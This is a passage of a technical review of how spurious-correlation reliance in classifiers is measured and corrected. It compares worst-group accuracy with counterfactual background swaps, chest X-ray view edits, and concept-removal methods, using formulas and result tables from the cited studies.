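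The refit set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin data and 65% on Waterbirds. Among the skin features, it zeroed the weights of some that responded mainly to patches and kept the weights of some that responded only to lesions. Other features responded to the lesion when no patch was present but to the patch instead when there was one, and some of these kept large weights.

This suggests that some reliance remains, but the evidence comes from only a handful of images, and Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate. Two mixed features can also cancel each other's response to a patch, as in the last row of the two-feature example. Wang and Lu's cue measure, which removes a cue and records the change in score, would avoid this problem.

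Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, made a measurement of this kind on a version of Dominoes with digits above photographs. They replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from another image and recorded how far the network's output moved. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total movement with ERM, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation. DFR therefore closed a little under half of the gap. (The measure is a ratio, so a stronger response to the photograph raises it even if the response to the digit stays the same.)

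Chew and Wang's explanation also accounts for mixed features. Individual locations in an activation map tended to respond to either the digit or the photograph, but most image networks average each map over all locations before the last layer, which blends the two responses into one number. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which locations to weight, and trained it with the last layer on balanced data. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%, but accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups rose only from 75.6% to 79.0%. On Colored MNIST, where digit and colour occupy the same pixels, the module did no better than DFR.

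Networks can also lose usable information before the last layer in ways other than averaging. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer. They got significantly higher WGA on several benchmarks by refitting a classifier on selected features from all layers.

ImageNet networks tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining only the last layer reduced this tendency much less than training the whole network, which also changes the features. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network on images with altered textures, the share of conflicting images that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

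### When worst-group accuracy tracks the features

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, provide the main opposing evidence. They trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with increasingly strong correlations and estimated how much information the features carried about the digit and about the colour. As the correlation grew, the features carried more information about colour and less about the digit, and worst-group accuracy fell. Just Train Twice kept worst-group accuracy higher under strong correlations, and its features carried less information about colour.

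Correct-N-Contrast acts on the features directly. It first trains an ERM network and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. A second network then learns to give similar features to images with the same label but different ERM predictions, and dissimilar features to images with different labels but the same prediction. If the first network classified a duck in a forest as a landbird, the duck's features in the second network should end up close to those of ducks on lakes and far from those of sparrows in forests. The second network learns to classify the images at the same time.

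The table compares the full method with three versions that choose the pairs less carefully. The first selects all pairs by label alone, while the other two relax only the rule for dissimilar pairs. Each cell gives WGA in per cent, followed by an estimate of how much information the features carry about the attribute.

| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs by label alone | 62.3 / 0.484 | 61.5 / 0.322 |
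| Dissimilar pairs by label | 82.2 / 0.160 | 79.2 / 0.238 |
| Dissimilar pairs by ERM prediction | 86.1 / 0.016 | 75.0 / 0.213 |
| Full method | 88.5 / 0.002 | 88.8 / 0.145 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (WGA) rises each time the attribute information falls. The same is true on CelebA except in the third row, where the features also carry the least information about hair colour and WGA varies by 5.9 points between runs.

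Zhang and colleagues support the pattern with a theorem. For each class, take the average distance between the features of images in different groups, and call the largest such distance *L*_align. If the last-layer weights have size at most *B*, and the loss changes by at most *C*₁ per unit of score and never exceeds *C*₂, then with probability 1 − *ε*

$$\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}-\mathcal L_{\text{average}}\;\le\;B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}+\max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\varepsilon)}{n_g}}$$

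Here *k* is the number of groups in the class and *n_g* is the size of group *g* in training. Making the last layer's inputs similar across the groups of a class thus limits how much worse one group can do than the class average. The limit is loose for rare groups. With 56 waterbirds on land and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss.

In the notation above, a background swap changes the score by at most the size of *w* times the size of *δ*, but a small change in the score does not imply that *δ* is small. Correct-N-Contrast makes *δ* small, so no last layer of moderate size can use the background much. DFR leaves *δ* large and retrains the last layer to find a *w* that does not respond to it. DFR's WGA of 92.9% on Waterbirds, above Correct-N-Contrast's 88.5%, shows that WGA can be high even when the features retain the attribute.

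The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues trained the features and last layer together on correlated data. A last layer trained on such data tends to use background information if the features contain it, so WGA falls as that information increases. On balanced data, the background doesn't help predict the label, so refitting the last layer removes this relationship. Reducing attribute information is also not enough by itself to produce a high WGA. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training on CelebA made gender harder to decode from many networks, but none of their ERM models exceeded a WGA of 51% before the last layer was refit.

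### Whitening the features

A September 2026 study by Holstege and colleagues changes the weights in another way that needs neither group labels nor balanced groups. It starts from the penalty on squared weights that researchers commonly add when they fit a linear classifier to a network's features. Suppose the features vary with a standard deviation of 5 along a background direction and 1 along a bird direction. To move a typical image's score by one unit, the classifier needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. The penalties are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for using the background is 25 times smaller.

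In general, let *λ_k* be the variance of the features along direction *k*, and *v_k* the standard deviation that this direction contributes to the score. The penalty is then

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. Regularisation then penalises all directions equally. Standardisation, which scales each feature separately, does not achieve this because it leaves the features correlated.

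On Waterbirds, whitening raised WGA by 13.5 points over the untransformed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also raised WGA significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds. Whitening is reversible, so the whitened features contain exactly as much information about the background as the originals, and the rise in WGA again came from the last-layer weights.

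Holstege and colleagues confirmed that the classifiers fitted after whitening depend more on low-variance directions. This was also true on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy did not improve. The method assumes that the spurious attribute lies along high-variance directions, which may not be true of negation words. These words may also be partly legitimate evidence, since a "not" can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

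Even when the assumption holds, whitening removes the preference for large-variance features and leaves the correlation in the data. The study proves what happens in a simulated dataset with equally common labels, one core feature, one spurious feature, and more noise features than training examples. If *ρ* is the correlation between attribute and label in training, and *σ*² the noise variance of both the core feature and the spurious feature before scaling, its limits imply

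$$\frac{r}{m}\;\to\;\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

Reliance on the spurious feature no longer depends on that feature's scale. With an attribute that matches the label in 90% of examples (*ρ* = 0.8) and the study's noise level of *σ* = 0.1, reliance is about 2% of the core signal. With *σ* = 1 it is 59%, because the attribute adds more information about the label on correlated data when the core feature is noisy.

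## Tests that change the spurious attribute and watch the prediction

Refitting the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) whether or not the new weights cancel the background's influence. A more direct test replaces the background while keeping the bird, its pose and its size the same, then runs the model on the original and edited images. Any difference between the outputs comes from the edit.

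Let $x_i$ be an original image, $x_i'$ the edited version, $f$ the model's answer and $z$ its score for the answer it gave to the original. The two usual summaries are the average change in score and the share of answers that change:

$$\text{Shift}=\frac1n\sum_i\big|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big|\qquad \text{Flip}=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big]$$

The shift must be measured in absolute values because moving a duck from a forest to a lake raises its score and the reverse move lowers it, so the two changes would otherwise cancel.

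Swapping the background between land and water moves the toy classifier's score by 2*r*, but replacing it with plain grey moves the score by only *r* if grey scores halfway between the two. Shifts from swaps and removals therefore can't be compared directly.

The flip rate can be measured on every test image, including those from the common groups. Waterbirds has 5,794 test images, but only 642 of them show waterbirds on land. A flip rate of 10% across all the images would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for an accuracy of 90% on the smaller group.

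### Reliance compared with an optimal classifier

Some use of a spurious attribute can be rational. Suppose the toy classifier has a core signal of 2, both kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The classifier with the fewest errors then has a reliance of ln(0.95/0.05)/(2 × 2) = 0.74. It gets 99.2% of the images right, while a classifier that ignores the background gets 97.7%. But its WGA is 89.7%, lower than the 97.7% of the classifier that ignores the background.

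Increasing reliance up to 0.74 reduces overall error but causes more errors on the rare groups. Whether that is a fault depends on the data the model will be used on and on whose errors matter. Increasing reliance beyond 0.74 raises overall error as well.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, build this comparison into their definition. They generate data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature *z_s* and a core feature *z_c*, so they can show a trained model any combination of the two. They probe it on an even grid of 900 combinations and compute

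$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\left(\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

where *ŷ_i* is the model's answer, coded here as 1 or 0, which gives the paper's stated range of −1 to 1. The first term is how much more often the model answers "1" for one sign of the shortcut than for the other. The second term is the same difference for the core feature. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier for the training data.

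With this measure, Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely more on a feature that is easier to extract than on one that is more predictive. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A ResNet-18, a small image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. This could help explain why networks favour backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the bird does.

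### What remains after a correction

Wang and Lu provide the most direct comparison of WGA with the effect of a background swap. They replaced each Waterbirds background with one of the opposite kind, and in UrbanCars they changed the background and the second object separately. They kept only pairs in which the edit lowered the score of the model's original answer by at least 0.5, which was about half of the usable pairs.

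Their summary is the normalised cue residual:

$$\text{residual}=\frac{D\big(p_{\text{corrected}}(x),\,p(x\setminus q)\big)}{D\big(p(x),\,p(x\setminus q)\big)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the original model's prediction, *p*(*x* \ *q*) is its prediction for the edited image, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A residual of 1 means the correction did not change the prediction, and 0 means the corrected prediction matches the original model's prediction for the edited image.

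Wang and Lu's own correction, Evidence Reset, works inside a frozen ERM network. At a chosen layer, it blanks the part of the network's internal state that corresponds to the background. A small trained module then fills it with an estimate of what the edited image would have produced there. The table gives WGA in per cent and the residual, averaged over two network types.

| Method | Waterbirds: WGA / residual | UrbanCars: WGA / residual |
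|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8 / 0.89 | 47.7 / 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2 / 0.68 | 65.0 / 0.74 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8 / 0.61 | 66.2 / 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 91.0 / 0.64 | 68.9 / 0.70 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8 / 0.14 | 77.3 / 0.17 |

At face value, the established corrections greatly raised worst-group accuracy but left most of the cue's influence in place. The group accuracies suggest a larger reduction in that influence. If the toy classifier fits and has no offset, the Waterbirds accuracies on bias-aligned images and on the worst group imply that group DRO cut *r* from about 0.69 to 0.19.

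The residuals cannot settle this disagreement, because the paper defines them only for outputs of the reset step. Without that step, the numerator and denominator are the same, so the residual is 1 regardless of how much the model uses the background. Wang and Lu state this in their appendix, and two later tables list a residual of 1.00 for ERM, with the same WGA as in the main comparison. The paper gives no formula that would produce 0.89, and none that would apply to group DRO or last-layer retraining.

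The main comparison also includes the original network's predictions for the edited images. Their residual should be 0 if the reference is the same edited image, but on Waterbirds it is 0.36. The table is therefore weak evidence that group DRO or last-layer retraining leaves most of the reliance in place. A reader could check the claim from each corrected model's average shift and flip rate, calculated on the same pairs.

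The residual is better defined when Wang and Lu compare different changes to the same frozen network. For UrbanCars, they reset the influence of the background, the second object, or both. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy across the eight groups formed by combining car type, background and second object.

| Influence reset | WGA | Background residual | Object residual |
|---|---|---|---|
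| None | 47.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background | 68.1% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Object | 65.8% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Background, then object | 80.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points to 68.1%, close to group DRO's 68.9%, but left the object's influence unchanged. A model can therefore score at that level while still relying fully on one of the two attributes, even when the groups include both.

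Wang and Lu compared nine ways of altering the internal state of the same networks and found that higher WGA generally went with a lower residual (rank correlation 0.93). WGA ranged from 78.8 to 87.5% and the residual from 0.47 to 0.07. This agreement is easier to obtain than agreement between separately trained models, because every version starts from the same ability to recognise birds and cars.

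On Waterbirds, a low residual still does not quite mean low reliance on the background, because the edited image has the opposite background instead of none. Suppose the network gives a duck log-odds of 2 for "waterbird" on a lake and −2 in a forest. A correction that made the network ignore the background would give 0, halfway between them, and the residual would be 0.27. A residual of zero would mean that the network treats the duck on the lake as if it were in the forest.

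Wang and Lu also used ImageNet-9, which shows the same objects on different backgrounds. An ERM network classified 72.8% of the images correctly when the background came from the same class as the object, and 58.7% when it was random. Since the objects are the same in both sets, the 14.1-point gap must come from the backgrounds, and the network's prediction must change for at least 14.1% of the objects. Evidence Reset reduced the gap to 7.7 points, mostly by raising accuracy on random backgrounds to 64.7%. Matched sets like these avoid the main objection to comparing natural groups, that one group may contain harder images.

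### Chest X-rays redrawn from another view

Medical images rarely have separable backgrounds, so researchers need a generative model to change the spurious attribute. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained one that redraws a patient's X-ray as if the beam had passed through the chest in the opposite direction. The beam's direction can become a shortcut for detecting an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, because patients with severe effusions are less mobile and staff more often image them lying down, from front to back.

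Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion. They then changed only the view and counted how often each classifier's answer changed. This flip rate rose with the strength of the correlation (rank correlation 0.94), from 11% without a correlation to 47% with the strongest one. On real images, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten.

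These results show that a classifier can rely heavily on the view without an obvious sign of it in overall performance. They do not show that WGA would have failed to detect this reliance. AUC pools all patients, and using the shortcut raises it when the test set has the same correlation as the training set. Separate accuracies for each combination of view and effusion might have revealed the reliance, given enough patients in the rare combinations.

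The 11% flip rate without a correlation probably reflects side effects of the edit as well as instability in the classifier. Xing and colleagues used an independent classifier to check whether effusion status had survived various edits. Its predictions matched the patient's original label for 72.6% of images after a change of view, 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age. Some of the mismatches are the checking classifier's own errors, but the lower figure for view suggests that this edit sometimes altered the signs of effusion too. The 36-point rise is therefore better evidence of shortcut use than the 47% flip rate alone.

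Xing and colleagues also used the generator to correct the classifiers, by adding copies of the training images with the view reversed. Under the strongest correlation, the corrected classifier had a flip rate of 11.5%, compared with 59.3% for an untreated one. (The 59.3% is higher than the 47% in the first experiment, although the paper describes the setting as the same.) Duplicating images from the rare combinations did not keep the flip rate near its uncorrelated level at every strength of correlation. Such duplication is a form of group balancing, which often raises WGA on the standard benchmarks.

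The generated copies were successful, but the classifier was trained and tested on images from the same generator, so it may have learned to give stable answers on generated images in particular. Testing it with a second generator, or with real pairs of X-rays taken from both views on the same day, would be a more independent test.

### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compare accuracy with a different behavioural measure. They study explanation-guided training, which uses an outline of the relevant object to teach a model where its evidence should come from. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a background whose type matched the clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in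 50, 80 or 95% of the training images.

They measured accuracy on a test set with randomly assigned shortcuts. With ten classes, a random shortcut matches the label 10% of the time, so this accuracy is close to the unbiased accuracy used for Colored MNIST. For the behavioural measure, they showed each model the object on a plain background, and then the shortcut without the object:

$$\Phi=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{object only}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

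A positive value means that the model does better with the object alone than with the shortcut alone. The study tested four training methods on a ResNet-18 and on a pretrained transformer:

- **Sufficiency** also trains on images of the object with everything else removed.
- **Uncertainty** penalises confident answers when the object is missing.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution outside the object, where attribution is an estimate of how much each pixel affects the answer.
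- **Alignment** pushes the attribution map to match the outline of the object.

The two measures agreed most closely for ordinary training and for Sufficiency. As the correlation grew stronger, ordinary models lost accuracy on random shortcuts and predicted the label more accurately from the shortcut alone. Sufficiency improved both accuracy and *Φ* for the patch and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Its average gain in accuracy reached 4.8 percentage points.

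Agreement was weaker for the colour cast, which also covers the object and so remains when the rest of the image is removed. Uncertainty sometimes reduced shortcut-only accuracy, but it often reduced object-only accuracy too and rarely improved accuracy on random shortcuts. Combining all four methods sometimes sharply reduced shortcut-only accuracy without producing the largest gain in accuracy under shift.

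Methods that directly change the attribution maps increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. An attribution map that highlights the bird is therefore poor evidence that a correction has removed the model's reliance on the background.

The training methods use some of the same kinds of images as the test. Sufficiency trains on objects against the same kind of plain background as the object-only test, so some of its improvement in *Φ* may come from familiarity. Uncertainty also trains on images without the object. The gain in accuracy on complete images does not have this problem, so it makes Sufficiency's result on patches and backgrounds more convincing than *Φ* alone would.

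Shortcut-only accuracy can also exaggerate a shortcut's effect on ordinary images. A toy classifier with *m* = 4, *r* = 1 and no offset gets 84% of shortcut-only images right, because the background is its only evidence, but swapping the background on complete images changes only 0.1% of its answers. Dembinsky and colleagues could measure the effect on complete images by keeping the object and changing only the shortcut, which their synthetic images allow.

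### Artefacts and attributes that cannot be changed alone

An edit can leave traces that influence the model, such as a halo around a bird or an unnatural texture. This is less of a problem for Waterbirds because its original images are already composites, so a new background requires the same cutting and pasting as the old one. Wang and Lu required that pixels outside the edited region change by no more than one brightness level out of 255 on average.

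A sham edit can estimate the effect of editing itself. The researcher replaces one land scene with another, rather than with water. If the land-to-water swap flips 12% of predictions and the land-to-land swap flips 4%, perhaps 8 percentage points come from the difference between land and water. Wang and Lu used sham edits when they traced a cue's influence through the network. With a generative model, the equivalent control is to regenerate an X-ray without asking for a change of view.

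Some attributes cannot be edited without changing something else. Changing the apparent gender of a CelebA portrait may also change hair length, make-up or jaw shape, and a researcher must decide which of these count as gender. Inserting "not" into a sentence from MultiNLI can change the correct label. Wang and Lu limit their method to cues that can be removed without changing the label, and to cues with a definite location in the image.

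Even when an edit is possible, the measured rate can depend on how the researcher judges whether the edit worked. Xing and colleagues used six public classifiers to check whether their generator had added or removed an effusion as requested. On identical images, the success rate ranged from 32.0 to 47.2% depending on the classifier, although the competing generators ranked in nearly the same order under all six. Comparisons between models tested with the same edits are therefore more reliable than any single flip rate.

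A study should report both the average shift in score and the flip rate, because a score can shift without changing the answer. The flip rate also includes wrong answers that become right, so someone interested in harm should separately count right answers that become wrong.

### When worst-group accuracy is the better measure

WGA is more useful than a background swap to someone who mainly wants fewer errors on real minority examples, because only WGA measures those errors. When the toy classifier's reliance on the background is removed and its offset is left intact, its predictions never change after a swap, but it misclassifies 16% of waterbirds. When the offset is removed instead, 6% of its predictions change, but it misclassifies only 7% of its worst group. A user who sorts photographs like those in the test set should prefer the second version.

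Flip rates also need to be reported alongside an accuracy score, because a model that gives nearly every image the same label rarely changes its prediction. Worst-group accuracy can identify such a model without any edited images.

Real minority examples can differ from the majority in ways that an edit does not reproduce. For example, changing the gender in a portrait of a blond woman may produce a man with long, carefully lit blond hair, but many real blond men have short hair, and some of their photographs are dark. A model could give the same answer before and after every edit and still fail on those men. Accuracy measured on real blond men includes these failures, whatever the cause.

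A hospital that wants to miss fewer effusions in patients who cannot stand should count the missed cases among those patients, which doesn't require an image generator. If the hospital plans to start imaging healthier patients lying down, it may have few real X-rays of such patients. Edited X-rays could then be the best available warning that the classifier will raise false alarms.

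## Worst-group accuracy as the verdict on concept-based corrections

To correct a spurious correlation, researchers sometimes look for the part of a network that represents a named concept, such as "water background", and suppress it. They usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy (WGA), as they do other corrections, rather than by direct evidence that the concept no longer affects the answer.

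### Finding a concept and suppressing it

Suppose a researcher has photographs of waterbirds on water and on land. The researcher can compute a concept direction *v* for water by subtracting the mean features of the land photographs from those of the water photographs and scaling the result to length one. Both sets must show the same class, because otherwise *v* would also contain the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

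Projection then removes this direction from the features *h* of every image:

$$h' = h - v\,v^\top(h-h_0)$$

Here *h*₀ is the mean of the images without the concept. All images now have the same value along *v*, so later layers cannot use it. A sensitivity penalty leaves the features in place and retrains the network with an extra term in the loss, where *s* is the score and *λ* sets the strength:

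$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,(\nabla_h s\cdot v)^2$$

The extra term is zero when a small step along *v* does not change the score.

Both methods depend on an accurate *v*. Suppose the bird and the background lie along perpendicular directions, and the classifier gives each a weight of 1. If *v* is 20 degrees off the background direction, towards the bird, projection reduces the weight on the bird, the core signal, to 0.56. It also changes the weight on the background to −0.20, which slightly reverses the classifier's reliance on it.

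Projection removes all variation in the features along any chosen *v*, so checking for that variation would not reveal this error. Researchers need a test that does not depend on *v*, and WGA is convenient because it requires only group labels for the test set and lets them compare concept-based corrections with every other kind.

### A comparison with very few minority images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three corrections based on explanations of the network:

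- **P-ClArC** projects out a concept direction and retrains the layers after it.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains with a sensitivity penalty.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** edits each training image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the edited image still belongs to its old class, the image joins the training set with its old label.

Their five datasets have two labels each. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. Two datasets use CelebA portraits. In one, the label is smiling and the attribute is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, the label is blond hair and the attribute is gender. Camelyon17 contains tissue images with or without cancer, coloured differently by two hospitals. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their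 stage of growth.

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the attribute matches the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class have the same attribute value, and the other class is split evenly. Every minority group has eight training images and two validation images. The table gives average-group accuracy and then WGA on the test set, in per cent. Corrections that needed group labels used the true ones.

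| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
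| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
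| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally did better, and that CFKD was the most consistent. It had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But CFKD's teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on group-balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because, outside Follicles, it had only 32 images, and the network had usually already learned to classify them perfectly.

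Worst-group accuracy (WGA) and average-group accuracy sometimes rank methods differently. On symmetric Squares, group DRO has a higher WGA than P-ClArC, but its average-group accuracy is 17 points lower. Random guessing would also have a higher WGA than P-ClArC, since it would score about 50%.

In other rows, worst-group accuracy (WGA) rises while average-group accuracy hardly changes. On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC gains 12.8 points of WGA and loses 0.3 points of average-group accuracy. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC gains 15.2 points of WGA and 0.9 points of average-group accuracy. Moving the decision threshold can produce this pattern, and the comparison doesn't include an uncorrected network with a tuned threshold.

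Such an effect is possible in the asymmetric versions even though their labels are equally common. In asymmetric Blond's training data, blond women outnumber other women 49 to 25, while other men outnumber blond men 25 to 1. The log-odds of "blond" are therefore 0.7 for women and −3.2 for men. Half the difference, about 1.9, is reliance on gender. The average, −1.3, is an offset against "blond" that a new threshold could remove.

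### Labels from clustered explanations

All the methods except CFKD need attribute labels, and Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain these with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a map for each image of what contributed to the network's answer, then clusters similar maps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut.

This worked almost perfectly on Squares, but only five of the nine datasets yielded usable labels. In one minority group of the Smiling data, 80% of the images SpRAy assigned to the group belonged to other groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which attribute they were looking for.

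Some failures pointed to other possible shortcuts. The Blond clusters followed background colour instead of gender, and the symmetric Camelyon17 clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some images. These properties have no group labels, so the WGA scores in the table would not show whether a correction reduced or increased reliance on them.

### Choosing settings with two images per group

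Delzer and Bender chose the settings of every method except CFKD by average-group accuracy on the validation set. A minority group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0, 50 or 100%. If 20 settings each had a true accuracy of 50% on that group and their errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly classify both images correctly.

On symmetric Squares, the SpRAy labels were almost identical to the true ones, but RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 75.2% with SpRAy labels and 53.6% with true labels. On symmetric Smiling, where the SpRAy labels were much worse, using them instead of the true labels raised group DRO's WGA from 4.8% to 40.8% and lowered RR-ClArC's from 32.6% to 12.6%. One of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-scoring settings on the mislabelled validation set would have nearly matched the average-group accuracy achieved with true labels, but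 validation did not select it.

P-ClArC had a similar problem on asymmetric Blond. Validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. Delzer and Bender call model selection under these conditions unreliable. They also corrected only one trained network per dataset, so their results do not show how much the rankings would vary between networks.

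### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal state of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female. They corrected the classifier without using any examples that broke this correlation between gender and profession.

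They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal state into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 most important. After reading texts that activated these features, they set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated words. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original confounded data.

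The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once against profession and once against gender, counting "nurse" as "female". If *P* and *G* are these two scores, the mean accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting biographies follow:

$$A=P+G-\tfrac12,\qquad C=P-G+\tfrac12,\qquad A-C=2G-1$$

The table adds these two means to the published scores, in per cent.

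| Classifier | Profession | Gender | WGA | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

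The gender score shows that the gap between aligned and conflicting biographies fell from 75 points to 8, and then to 4 after retraining. WGA alone could not show whether the worst group improved because the classifier used gender less or because it recognised professions better. A gender score near 50% is not enough by itself, because a classifier that calls everyone a nurse also gets 50%, but the profession score rules that out here.

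Together, the scores also rule out a threshold change as the explanation. The original classifier's accuracy on the two conflicting groups, male nurses and female professors, averaged 24.5%, and the lower of the two was 24.4%, so it did almost equally badly on both. Moving the threshold would have raised accuracy on one group and lowered it on the other.

After the features were removed, accuracy on the two conflicting groups was no longer equal, at 76% and about 93%. If the toy classifier describes this case well, moving the threshold would raise worst-group accuracy to about 86%. Much of the further gain from retraining could therefore come from a change in threshold.

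Marks and colleagues also report a version in which they chose the 55 features using gender labels on balanced data. It scores 88.5% on profession and 54.3% on gender, almost the same as the version that used human judgement, but its WGA is only 62.9%. These three numbers can't all be correct if the four groups are the same size. With that profession score and WGA, the gender score would have to be at least 57% or at most 43%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that human judgement chose better features.

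### Removing location heads from CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studies CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. CLIP can classify a bird without training on Waterbirds by choosing the class description closest to the image. Its image representation is a sum of contributions, many of them from attention heads, which are parallel units that gather information from different parts of the image.

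For each head in the last four layers, Gandelsman and colleagues found the text descriptions that best accounted for the variation in its output. Some heads mostly distinguished shapes or colours, and others distinguished places. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of the location heads with their averages and measured WGA on Waterbirds. As a baseline, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. The table gives WGA in per cent for three versions of CLIP.

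| Network | Before | Best random removal | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The random baseline shows that removing heads can raise WGA without targeting the background. For ViT-L, the best random removal accounts for 10 of the 25 points gained. The remaining 15 are good evidence that the choice of heads mattered. For ViT-B, the lead over random removal is 5.2 points, slightly less than the 5.4 needed for significance in an unpaired comparison with 642 images per group.

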